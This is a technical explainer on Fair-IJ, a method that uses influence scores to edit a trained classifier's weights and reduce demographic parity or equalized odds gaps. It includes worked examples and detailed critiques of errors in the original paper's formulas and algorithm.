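# Editing a trained classifier's weights with influence scores to reduce group disparity

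## Group disparity and the ways of reducing it

A classifier is a computer program that learns to sort cases into categories from past cases with known answers. A lender might use one to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and a comment site might use one to detect toxic comments. Either program can be right most of the time and still treat groups of people unequally. The lender's program may reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, and the comment site's may flag harmless comments because they mention Muslims. Researchers call such a difference a group disparity, and *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are hundreds of methods for reducing it. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) introduces one of them, Fair-IJ, which estimates how much each training example contributed to the disparity. It then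 changes the trained classifier once, without retraining it, as if the worst examples had never been in the data.

### What training produces

The lender's classifier consists mostly of numbers called weights, written together as θ. It uses them to combine an applicant's details, such as income, debts and years in the present job, into a predicted probability of repayment, say 0.73. If the probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, it predicts that the applicant will repay. A neural network does the same with many more weights, arranged in layers.

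The lender sets the classifier's weights by training it on past loans. Each prediction is scored with a loss, a number that is small when the predicted probability was close to what happened and large when it was far off. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training software repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, until the average loss over the training data roughly levels off. The lender keeps some past loans out of training as a validation set, for comparing versions of the classifier, and usually others as a test set for the final score. The classifier this procedure produces, before anyone has tried to make it fairer, is the base model.

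The average loss is calculated without group membership, so the lender has to sort people by a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or religion to check for a disparity. Deleting that attribute from the inputs may not remove the disparity, because other inputs can stand in for it. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey by Caton and Haas (2020), lists occupation and working hours among the proxies for gender, and zip code among those for race. Studies it reviews found that deletion lowered accuracy without making the predictions less discriminatory.

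### Two ways to measure the gap

Suppose the lender tests the classifier on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and knows who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Would repay, and approved | 560 | 350 |
| Would not repay | 300 | 500 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 60 | 50 |
| All approved | 620 | 400 |

The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. With ŷ for the prediction (1 means approve) and s for the group,

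$$\Delta DP = |P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)|$$

The lender approves 62% of group A and 40% of group B, so the gap is 0.22.

The equalized odds gap compares people who have the same true label y. It takes the difference in approval rates among those who would repay, takes it again among those who would not, and adds the two:

$$\Delta EO = \sum_{y=0}^{1} |P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1, y) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0, y)|$$

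Among people who would repay, the lender approves 80% of group A and 70% of group B. Among people who would not repay, it approves 20% and 10%. The gap is the sum of these two differences, 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so it can be as high as 2.

The measures can give different results for the same classifier. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay a loan, a classifier that approves exactly those people has an equalized odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.20. Closing that gap would mean refusing some people in A who would repay, or approving some in B who would not. Caton and Haas identify this as the drawback of demographic parity, which does not account for real differences between the groups. Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it treats the recorded labels as correct. A lender normally learns who repaid only among people it approved, and the "true" toxicity of a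 comment is the opinion of some annotators. Which gap to reduce depends on why the groups' labels differ, which cannot be determined by arithmetic.

Papers also define the "odds" disparity differently, so a figure from one is not directly comparable with a figure from another. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, average the two signed differences instead of adding their absolute values, which gives 0.10 for the lender. With this definition, a disparity against group B among good borrowers can cancel one in its favor among bad borrowers.

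A classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores zero on both gaps, so a small gap means little without a measure of accuracy next to it. Plain accuracy can mislead here. In CivilComments, a large collection of reader comments, 7.99% are toxic according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). A moderator's program that never flagged anything would be right 92% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on the two classes:

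$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

TP and TN count the toxic and harmless comments that the program classifies correctly, FN counts the toxic ones it misses, and FP counts the harmless ones it flags. A program that never flags anything classifies 0% of the toxic comments and 100% of the harmless ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as chance. The base models that Sattigeri and colleagues trained on this dataset score only 57% to 60%, so any fairness method has little accuracy above chance to lose.

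### Replacing decisions with probabilities

Both gaps are calculated from yes/no predictions, which makes them hard to use with a gradient-based method. A tiny change in one weight might move an applicant's probability from 0.46 to 0.47, but the prediction is still no, so the gap doesn't change. When a slightly larger change moves an applicant's probability past 0.5, the gap jumps. The gap's slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't show which way to move the weights.

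The usual way out is to replace each group's share of positive predictions with its average predicted probability, which varies smoothly with the weights. For demographic parity, with h for the predicted probability, the substitute is

$$M(\theta) = \left|\,\text{mean of } h_\theta(x) \text{ over } s=1 \;-\; \text{mean of } h_\theta(x) \text{ over } s=0\,\right|$$

The version for equalized odds takes the same averages separately for each true label. The absolute value still has a kink where the two averages are equal, but Sattigeri and colleagues point out that they are rarely equal in practice.

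The substitute can be much smaller or larger than the gap it replaces. If everyone in group A had a probability of 0.51 and everyone in group B had 0.49, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but the lender would approve all of A and none of B. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.55, the averages would differ by 0.40, but the lender would approve everyone. Real predictions are more spread out than this, so the two quantities tend to move together, but a method that shrinks one still has to be tested on the other.

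Savani and colleagues get around the problem differently. One of their methods needs no gradient of the gap. It multiplies the weights by random noise many times and keeps the version that does best on the validation set. Another trains a second network, a critic, to predict the bias in a small batch of cases. The critic's output is differentiable, so training can lower the predicted bias.

### Where one can intervene

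A developer can act on the data, on the training, on the trained weights or on the outputs.

| Place | Usual name | What changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Pre-processing | The training examples, or how much each one counts | Training data with group labels; a new training run |
| Training | In-processing | The objective that training minimizes | Training data with group labels; control of the training procedure; a new training run |
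| Trained weights | Intra-processing | The weights of the finished classifier | The weights; a validation set with group labels; for some methods the training data |
| Outputs | Post-processing | The predictions | Predictions and group labels, for some methods also the group of each new case |

Changing the data lets the developer train almost any kind of model afterwards, but according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), such methods often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy the final model will lose. The same review says in-processing gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because training pursues both at once, typically by adding a fairness penalty to the loss that grows with the disparity. In-processing takes more computing time and depends on the particular model, as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in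 Machine Learning* (2026) also notes. Post-processing, for example setting a different approval threshold for each group, takes little computing time and works without access to the classifier's weights, so it cannot use any information they contain.

In practice, methods that retrain the model are more common. Among the GitHub projects in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 44.8% used in-processing, 37.9% pre-processing and 17.2% post-processing. Neither that study nor the two reviews from 2026 have a category for editing trained weights.

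Savani and colleagues coined the word "intra-processing" in 2020 for that missing category. They had in mind developers who adapt a large general-purpose network to a narrower task. They defined an intra-processing method as one that takes a trained model and a validation set and returns new weights. Fair-IJ fits this definition, although its inventors describe it as post-processing. Surveys of language models have since used the word differently. Defrance and colleagues record that in these surveys it covers changes made while a model is running, without further training, including adjustments to how the model picks its next word as well as edits to the model itself.

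### Why an owner might not retrain, and what an edit still needs

Sattigeri and colleagues say that policy, cost or technical feasibility may rule out retraining. Cost is the obvious obstacle for a large pre-trained network. Policy might be the obstacle at a bank whose risk department spent months approving the current model and would have to start over with a new one.

Retraining can also change the disparity. Savani and colleagues trained the same network ten times on each of three datasets, changing only the random starting point. On a dataset of bank marketing calls, accuracy hardly varied (0.901, with a standard deviation of 0.002), while the difference between age groups in the rate of correct positive predictions averaged −0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.051. An owner who retrains for an unrelated reason can therefore get a noticeably more or less unequal classifier by chance.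 This variation also makes comparisons between fairness methods unreliable when they are based on a single training run.

A Fair-IJ-style edit avoids retraining, but the owner needs access to the weights, which rules out a classifier rented from a vendor who exposes only its predictions. The owner also needs the original training data, which post-processing does not require, because the method computes a gradient for each training example. A bank that bought its model or deleted the training records may not have that data.

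The method needs group labels only for the data on which it measures the gap. This is normally the validation set, so the training examples don't need group labels. Sattigeri and colleagues note that one could measure the gap on the training data instead, which would then need them, but they got better results with a separate validation set. The edited classifier runs as before and needs no group labels for new cases. This matters a good deal in lending, where the lender may not know an applicant's race or may not be allowed to use it.

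### The datasets

Four datasets recur in the experiments.

**Adult** contains 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, usually with sex as the sensitive attribute. It is the field's standard test dataset, but a poor one. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) attributed the problem to the income threshold, which was at the 76th percentile of all incomes in 1994 but the 89th among women. Because so few women earned more than that, a simple model is 92.7% accurate on women against 85% overall, whereas models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups. When they lowered the threshold to around $25,000, closing the gap reduced accuracy significantly more. A method tested only on Adult can therefore appear to sacrifice less accuracy than it would on other data.

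**ACS Public Coverage** is one of the datasets that Ding and colleagues built to replace UCI Adult, using the American Community Survey, which is much larger than the survey behind Adult. The task is to predict whether someone under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. Nationwide, predicting the same answer for everyone is 70.2% accurate, and the better of the two models Ding and colleagues tested reached 78.5%. Sattigeri and colleagues use the 2014 records of about 98,000 Black and white Californians, with race as the sensitive attribute.

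**CivilComments** contains about two million comments from a platform that closed in 2017. Annotators rated the comments' toxicity and, for some 450,000 of them, marked which identities were mentioned. A comment's group therefore depends on what the text says, not on who wrote it. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how models perform on unfamiliar data, a standard classifier was 92.2% accurate on CivilComments on average and 56.0% on its worst group.

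**CelebA** contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes/no attributes per photograph, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). A common task is to recognize blond hair, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Their standard network was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on its worst group. Some of the error may come from the labels, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes as inconsistent and partly inaccurate.

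## From influence scores to a change in the weights

A classifier's owner could find out which training examples cause a disparity by leaving one example out, retraining, measuring the gap, and repeating this for every other example. On the Adult dataset, this would take tens of thousands of training runs, and testing groups of examples would take far more. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, count more than a billion ways to leave four points out of 400. At one second per run, trying them all would take over 33 years. Influence scores replace this retraining with a calculation that uses only the classifier's existing weights.

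### From the jackknife to Fair-IJ

The calculation comes from a problem in statistics, unrelated to fairness, of working out how much an estimate such as an average income would vary from one sample to another. One method, the jackknife, is to recalculate the estimate once for each observation, with that observation left out, and see how much the results differ.

In a 1972 memorandum at Bell Laboratories, L. A. Jaeckel described the infinitesimal jackknife, a version that needs no deletions. Peng, Mentch and Stefanski (2021), in *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, trace its construction to Jaeckel and to work by Richard von Mises in 1947. The statistician gives one observation very slightly more weight and calculates how fast the estimate changes. For an average, this rate is the observation's distance from the average, so an income of 90,000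 in a sample averaging 50,000 has a rate of 40,000. Squaring the rates, adding them up and dividing by n² approximates the estimate's variance. Other statisticians derived the same rate differently and called it the "influence curve", which gave influence scores their name.

A classifier's trained weights are also an estimate calculated from a sample, so the same reasoning applies to them. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to find the training points most responsible for a particular prediction. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) applied a similar idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, and identified the training documents whose removal would most reduce stereotypes in the embeddings. Sattigeri and colleagues then estimated the influence of training points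 on a classifier's group gap instead of on a single prediction. Their method, Fair-IJ, applies the estimated effect of removing points directly to the weights, rather than giving the owner a list of suspicious examples to remove before retraining.

### How the weights respond to one training point

Give each of the N training points a point weight $w_n$, a multiplier on its loss. Training then minimizes

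$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\ell_n(\theta)$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on point n. Ordinary training sets every point weight to 1. Setting one of them to 0 leaves that point out. The weights that minimize the loss depend on the point weights, so write them as θ(w), with $\hat\theta$ for the base model's weights.

Nobody has a formula for θ(w) in general, but its slope at the base model is easy to find. At a minimum the gradient of the loss is zero, whatever the point weights are:

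$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} w_m \nabla \ell_m(\theta(w)) = 0$$

Now increase $w_n$ a little. The left side changes for two reasons. Point n's gradient counts for more, which adds $g_n/N$ per unit of point weight, where $g_n$ is the gradient of point n's loss at the base model. The weights also move, and this changes every point's gradient. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, converts a movement of the weights into a change in the gradient. The total has to stay at zero, so the two changes must cancel:

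$$\frac{1}{N}g_n + H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw_n} = 0 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dw_n} = -\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}g_n$$

With a single weight θ, multiplying by $H^{-1}$ means dividing by the curvature. If a point contributes a slope of 0.02 to the average loss and the curvature is 4, doubling that point's contribution moves θ by about −0.005. On a flatter loss with a curvature of 0.4, the same doubling would move θ ten times as far.

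For logistic regression, the simplest model the lender might use, the gradient is the predicted probability of repayment minus the true label (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted), multiplied by the applicant's details x. An applicant with a predicted probability of 0.73 who repaid has a gradient of −0.27x. If the same applicant had defaulted, it would be 0.73x. Badly predicted cases therefore have more effect on the weights, and Koh and Liang warn that outliers can dominate the weights. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. An applicant with a common combination of income and debts has little effect because many similar applicants also constrain the weights, and the effect is larger when the combination is rare.

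Leaving a point out changes its point weight from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Multiplying the slope by −1 gives the estimated result of retraining without it:

$$\hat\theta_{-n} \approx \hat\theta + \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}g_n$$

The plus sign means that the weights move in a direction that raises the loss on the omitted point, as expected when the classifier is no longer fitted to it.

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, its Hessian is invertible, and training reached a minimum. Neural networks often fail the last condition because developers stop training early. Koh and Liang show that in this case a full correction step has two parts. The first is the change that further training would have made anyway, whichever point the owner picks. The second depends on the chosen point and is approximately the influence formula. Ghosh, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate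 Cross-Validation for Structured Models*, found that the approximation gets worse gradually as the starting weights get farther from the minimum. Sattigeri and colleagues rely on this result to justify applying the formula to networks.

### From the weights to the gap

The owner cares about the gap, so the next step is to find how the gap responds to the weights. Section 1's substitute M(θ), the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, has a gradient ∇M that lists how fast the gap would grow with each weight. Suppose group A has the higher average. Then ∇M is the average gradient of the predicted probability over group A minus the average over group B, both on the validation set. The chain rule combines it with the previous result:

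$$I_n = \frac{dM}{dw_n} = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla M(\hat\theta)^{T} H^{-1} g_n$$

This is the influence score of point n. A positive score means the gap grows when the point counts for more, so leaving the point out should shrink the gap by about $I_n$. A negative score means leaving it out should widen the gap. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025), the score is the change caused by removal, so a negative score marks a point whose removal improves fairness.

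For equalized odds, M is the sum of the absolute values of two such differences, one for each true label. Sattigeri and colleagues define the gap this way, but their formula for its influence scores takes a single absolute value of the sum. The two versions agree when both differences favor the same group, as they do for the lender in section 1. If the differences favor opposite groups, they cancel in the sum, and an edit based on the scores would aim to reduce a different quantity.

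At the minimum, the gradients $g_n$ add up to zero, so the scores do too, though a separate penalty on the size of the weights would disturb this slightly. Any classifier with nonzero scores therefore has some positive ones. A positive score is no evidence that an example is mislabeled or reflects prejudice, since an accurate record of an ordinary borrower may also pull the weights in a direction that widens the gap.

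### Adding the changes up

To estimate the effect of leaving out a whole set of points S, Fair-IJ adds their individual effects. The result is the edit:

$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n\in S} H^{-1}g_n$$

Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, give the general version, in which each point's contribution is multiplied by the change in its point weight, whether −1 or −0.3. They also point out that the Hessian takes the most computation, and that once the owner has its inverse, each new choice of point weights requires only one matrix-vector multiplication. For a large network, even one exact inverse is infeasible to compute, so Fair-IJ has to approximate it.

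Fair-IJ either keeps a point or drops it entirely. Sattigeri and colleagues considered searching over all possible point weights for the combination that brings the gap closest to zero, but decided that the search would be too slow for large models and would probably find fair but inaccurate classifiers. The resulting point weights would also be hard to interpret, whereas a point weight of 0 simply means that the point is dropped.

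The edit contains two approximations, which *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates. The edit treats θ(w) as linear in the point weights, and the prediction of the new gap treats M as linear in θ. Adding up individual effects is valid only because of these approximations. In real retraining, the effect of leaving out one point depends on which other points remain.

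### The missing 1/N

In equation 4 of the Fair-IJ paper, Sattigeri and colleagues give the slope of the weights as $-H^{-1}g_n$. This omits the factor 1/N in the formula above, although they define both the training loss and the Hessian as averages over N points. The conference version has the same equation. The omission carries over into their influence scores and the edit, so the edit as printed is N times as long as the step that estimates leave-out retraining.

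The printed formula is correct under two other conventions and may have come from one of them. Koh and Liang add ε times the loss of one point to the average loss. The derivative of the weights with respect to ε is then $-H^{-1}g_n$, but removing a point means setting ε to −1/N, which brings back the factor of 1/N. Ghosh and colleagues, who include one of Fair-IJ's inventors, use a sum of losses instead of an average. Their Hessian is N times larger, so its inverse already contains the 1/N.

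The omission changes how far the weights move but not which points Fair-IJ selects, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their signs and order unchanged. Fair-IJ also multiplies its estimates of inverse-Hessian products such as $H^{-1}g_n$ by a scaling factor chosen to give the smallest gap on the validation set. The candidate factors ranged from 0.01 to 10, too large to make up for the missing 1/N, which is about 0.00005 for the 21,815 training points in the Adult experiment. The equations don't show whether the software divides by N somewhere else. If it doesn't, the edit moves the weights in the direction of leave-out retraining, but by an amount tuned to the validation set. Such an edit may still reduce the gap, but it could no longer be interpreted as refitting the classifier without the dropped points, which is how Sattigeri and colleagues interpret it.

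### Which points to drop

With N training points there are $2^N$ ways to keep or drop each one. Proposition 3.1 of the Fair-IJ paper identifies the best of them, provided that the straight-line approximation is taken at face value. This approximation, the linearized gap, is

$$\bar{M}(w) = M(\hat\theta) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} I_n\,(w_n - 1)$$

According to the proposition, dropping every point with a positive score and keeping the rest gives the smallest linearized gap of any choice of zeros and ones. This minimum is never larger than the original gap.

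The proof treats each point separately, because a point's contribution to the sum doesn't depend on what happens to the others. A kept point has $w_n - 1 = 0$ and contributes nothing, while a dropped point has $w_n - 1 = -1$ and contributes $-I_n$. The owner can choose the smaller contribution for each point by dropping those with positive scores, where $-I_n$ is below zero, and keeping those with negative scores, where $-I_n$ is above zero. Points with a score of zero can be kept or dropped. Every contribution is then zero or negative, so the total cannot exceed $M(\hat\theta)$.

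Broderick and colleagues had used nearly the same argument in economics two years earlier. To test whether a study's conclusion could depend on a handful of observations, they limited removal to a small share of the data and selected the observations with the largest estimated effects in the chosen direction. In a Mexican microcredit study with 16,500 observations, removing one household changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. They also recommend rerunning the analysis once without the selected observations, which shows the actual effect of deleting them, however rough the approximation was.

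The proposition has no such check, and it concerns the linearized gap, not the gap of any actual classifier. Sattigeri and colleagues say that the true gap also falls "when the linearization is accurate", and they expect it to become less accurate as they drop more points. Giordano and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the error in the estimated weights vanishes as the training set grows if the number of dropped points stays fixed. That result doesn't cover dropping every positive-scoring point, because the number of such points usually grows with the training set. Koh and Liang had already named the removal of a whole subpopulation as an open question, since influence functions depend on the model not changing too much. In practice, Fair-IJ drops only the highest-scoring points and checks the edited classifier's gap on the validation set. This shows whether the edit worked,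 which is what the owner needs to know, but not whether retraining would have given the same classifier.

A second limitation is that the smallest linearized gap need not be near zero. M is an absolute difference and can't be negative, but its straight-line approximation can. A negative value predicts that the group with the lower average will now have the higher one. Under the proposition, −0.30 is better than 0, although an owner would consider it no improvement on +0.30.

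Accuracy doesn't appear in the proposition. Sattigeri and colleagues also describe a variant that calculates a second score for each point, its influence on the validation loss, and drops the point only if both scores are positive. They describe the variant as guaranteed to lower both the gap and the loss, but the guarantee depends on the same linearization. They saw no consistent benefit from it in early experiments and did not pursue it.

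### Four borrowers

A small example shows how much the edit can differ from retraining. Let x be a borrower's income, and let y be 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. The classifier has one weight, θ, and gives each borrower the score θx, with squared loss $(y - \theta x)^2$. At each of two income levels, one borrower repaid and one did not, so the training points (x, y) are (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1). In the validation data, the average income is 2 in group A and 1 in group B. The average scores are therefore 2θ and θ, so the gap is θ when θ is positive, and ∇M is 1.

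Least squares gives θ as the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 3/10 = 0.30. Each point's gradient is g = 2x(0.30x − y). The Hessian is the average of 2x², which is 20/4 = 5, so each point's influence score is −g/(4 × 5).

| Point (x, y) | Score θx | Gradient g | Influence score | Estimated θ without the point | θ after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
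| (1, 1) | 0.30 | −1.4 | +0.07 | 0.23 | 0.222 |
| (2, 0) | 0.60 | 2.4 | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.500 |
| (2, 1) | 0.60 | −1.6 | +0.08 | 0.22 | 0.167 |

When a single point is removed, the estimates have the right sign. They are close for points at x = 1 but too small for points at x = 2, because each of those points accounts for 40% of the curvature and the formula still includes that share after the point is removed.

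Applying the proposition means dropping the two points with positive scores, which are the two borrowers who repaid. Nothing is wrong with their records, but both raise θ, and a larger θ means a larger gap. The edit moves θ by −(0.07 + 0.08), from 0.30 to 0.15. Retraining on the two remaining borrowers, neither of whom repaid, gives θ = 0.

| Classifier | θ | Gap | Total squared error on the four points |
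|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Edit | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.325 |
| Retrained without the two points | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Edit without the factor 1/N | −0.30 | 0.30, reversed | 4.70 |

The retrained classifier gives everyone a score of 0 regardless of income, so it has perfect parity but no predictive value. The edited classifier is a poor estimate of it, but is more useful because it covers only half the distance from the original classifier to the retrained one. Better influence estimates would have brought the edit closer to the retrained classifier and made it less useful.

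The gap in this example is linear in θ, so the whole error comes from the curvature. Dropping the two borrowers halves the curvature, so θ moves twice as far as it would with the full curvature. *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) compares the influence formula with a Newton step, which subtracts the dropped point's share from the Hessian before inverting it. Extended to both borrowers, the Newton step gives the exact answer here, θ = 0, as it always does when the loss is quadratic. However, Ghosh and colleagues note that it generally requires computing and inverting a new Hessian for every set of points the owner wants to try, which often takes too much computation to be practical.

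The last row of the table uses the formula as the Fair-IJ paper prints it. With four training points, the step is four times too long, so θ moves by −0.60 and ends at −0.30. The gap is as large as before but now favors group B, and the classifier gives lower scores to people with higher incomes.

A reversal can happen with the correct formula too. If nonpayment is coded as −1 instead of 0 and the classifier is trained on only two borrowers, (1, −1) and (2, 1), then θ is 0.20 and the scores are −0.24 and +0.24. Dropping the second borrower gives a linearized gap of 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, so the edited classifier slightly favors group B. Retraining on the first borrower alone gives θ = −1, which makes the gap five times as large as the original and in the opposite direction.

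Dropping fewer points makes this problem less severe. If the owner of the four-point classifier drops only the highest-scoring borrower, (2, 1), the edit gives θ = 0.22 and a total squared error of 1.164, and retraining gives θ = 0.167 and an error of 1.278. Both classifiers have a smaller gap than the base model and still give higher scores to people with higher incomes.

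## Computing the edit for a neural network

In the four-borrower example, the Hessian was the single number 5, so applying its inverse meant dividing by 5. A network with D weights has a Hessian of D × D numbers. Computing it from N training points takes on the order of ND² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of D³, so doubling the number of weights makes the inversion take eight times as long.

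Storing the Hessian is just as much of a problem. In *M-FAC*, Frantar, Kurtic and Alistarh (2021) put the Hessian of ResNet50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, at 2.5 petabytes. One of the classifiers that Sattigeri and colleagues edited on CivilComments has only about 690,000 trained weights, but its Hessian would still fill 1.9 terabytes.

Fair-IJ needs only the products of H⁻¹ with particular vectors, not the whole matrix. Koh and Liang point out that software can compute Hv without forming H, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Computing H⁻¹v is harder.

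### Scoring every point with one product

Fair-IJ, which Sattigeri and colleagues set out as Algorithm 1, has six steps:

1. Compute ∇M, the gradient of the smooth version of the gap, on the validation set.
2. Compute r = H⁻¹∇M.
3. Compute the gradient $g_n$ of each training point and score the point by its dot product with r.
4. Rank the points with positive influence scores.
5. For growing values of k, apply the edit for the k highest-scoring points and measure the gap on the validation set.
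6. Keep the edited weights with the smallest gap.

The formula for the influence score contains $H^{-1}g_n$, which seems to call for a separate inverse-Hessian product for each of the 21,815 training points in Adult. But H is symmetric, so

$$\nabla M^T H^{-1} g_n = g_n^T H^{-1}\nabla M = g_n^T r$$

The owner computes r once, and each score then takes one dot product. Koh and Liang used the same trick in 2017 to score training points by their effect on a single prediction.

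The scores can be computed from the vector r, but the edit requires the sum of $H^{-1}g_n$ over the dropped points. The owner can add up those points' gradients and apply $H^{-1}$ to the total, which takes one more inverse-Hessian product for each k the owner tries. Scoring also requires a gradient for every training point, and *LoRIF* (2026) identifies storing or recomputing these gradients as a separate bottleneck. For the 690,000-weight classifier and its 269,038 training comments, storing the gradients would take about 740 gigabytes, so it makes more sense to recompute them in a pass over the data.

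Anyone implementing the paper's Algorithm 1 has to fix two things. The scoring line leaves out the minus sign in the influence formula, so the algorithm selects the points whose removal should widen the gap. The loop over k also stops at the first value that fails to lower the gap. Removing one person out of 21,815 may not change any yes/no prediction. If it doesn't, the gap stays the same and the loop returns the base model. Sattigeri and colleagues instead tried 40 values of k between 0 and 2,000, about 50 apart, in their experiments.

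### The Neumann series

The older way to compute H⁻¹v extends a fact about ordinary numbers. If a is between 0 and 2, then 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, so for a = 0.5 the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … approaches 2. The matrix version is the Neumann series:

$$H^{-1}v = v + (I-H)v + (I-H)^2v + \dots$$

Each new term takes one Hessian-vector product. Koh and Liang saved time by estimating each product from a single random training point. For a handwritten-digit classifier, they ran 5,000 steps, repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

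The series fails when the curvature is too large. For a = 4 the terms are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, so the sum never converges. The usual remedy is to divide H by a number larger than its largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction) and correct for this at the end. Dividing by 10 turns a curvature of 4 into 0.4, and the series converges. But it also turns a flat direction's curvature of 0.01 into 0.001, and after 1,000 terms the sum has reached only 63% of the right value. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping early is roughly equivalent to adding a constant to every curvature. This distorts the flat directions most, and in the paper's experiments those directions contributed a lot to the accuracy of influence scores.

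Sattigeri and colleagues rejected the Neumann series because earlier work had found it inaccurate and because searching for a suitable divisor takes a lot of computation. The second objection has since weakened. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) estimate the largest eigenvalue of the matrix to be inverted directly, and use the matrix's properties to set the divisor, the number of examples per step and the number of steps. In their illustration, an image network with 11 million weights needs about 150 steps and a language model with 7 billion needs about 2,000. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which omits part of the network's curvature but, unlike the Hessian, never has negative eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues would make the series diverge whatever the divisor.

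### The WoodFisher recurrence

Sattigeri and colleagues adapted a method from network compression instead. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, replace the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of $g_n g_n^T$ over the training points, which requires only gradients. In small networks they found that the two matrices had a similar structure but differed in scale. The inverse can be built up one gradient at a time:

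$$\hat{H}_{n+1}^{-1} = \hat{H}_n^{-1} - \frac{\hat{H}_n^{-1} g_{n+1} g_{n+1}^T \hat{H}_n^{-1}}{N + g_{n+1}^T \hat{H}_n^{-1} g_{n+1}}$$

The recurrence starts from the identity matrix divided by a small constant. It cannot diverge, but it stores D × D numbers, so for large networks Singh and Alistarh keep only blocks along the matrix's diagonal.

Fair-IJ's version, IHVP-WoodFisher, stores only vectors. Let $k_n$ be the current estimate of H⁻¹v. Updating it requires $o_n = \hat{H}_n^{-1} g_{n+1}$, the current inverse applied to the next gradient. That vector would normally have to be computed afresh for each new gradient. Sattigeri and colleagues assume that successive gradients are close to each other, which lets them update $o_n$ as well:

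$$o_{n+1} = o_n - \frac{o_n\, g_{n+1}^T o_n}{N + g_{n+1}^T o_n}, \qquad k_{n+1} = k_n - \frac{o_n\, g_{n+1}^T k_n}{N + g_{n+1}^T o_n}$$

The starting values are $o_1 = g_1$ and $k_1 = v$.

The assumption that gradients are similar from one example to the next is hard to defend. Two similar loan applicants have gradients in opposite directions if one repaid and the other defaulted, and either can follow the other in a shuffled dataset. The gradients also add up to zero at the minimum, so they can't all be alike unless they are all zero.

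The assumption also has a consequence that the paper doesn't mention. In the first equation, $g_{n+1}^T o_n$ is just a number, so the equation simplifies to

$$o_{n+1} = \frac{N}{N + g_{n+1}^T o_n}\, o_n$$

Every $o_n$ is therefore a multiple of the first gradient, $g_1$, and each update can change $k_n$ only along $g_1$. However many gradients the owner feeds in, the result is

$$H^{-1}v \approx v - c\,g_1$$

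for some number c. With tens of thousands of training points, c will usually be small, because each step divides by about N and the gradients largely cancel. The recurrence then returns something close to v, the vector it started with. Suppose v is (1, 1) and the curvatures in the two directions are 4 and 0.4. The correct answer is (0.25, 2.5), but the recurrence would normally stay near (1, 1), and no scaling factor can turn one into the other. With the four borrowers and v = 1, it gives 1.10, while the correct answer is 0.20.

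If the software follows the printed equations, Fair-IJ barely uses the Hessian. Each influence score is then close to the negative dot product of ∇M and a training point's gradient, and the edit adds the gradients of the dropped points to the weights, which is gradient ascent on the loss at those points.

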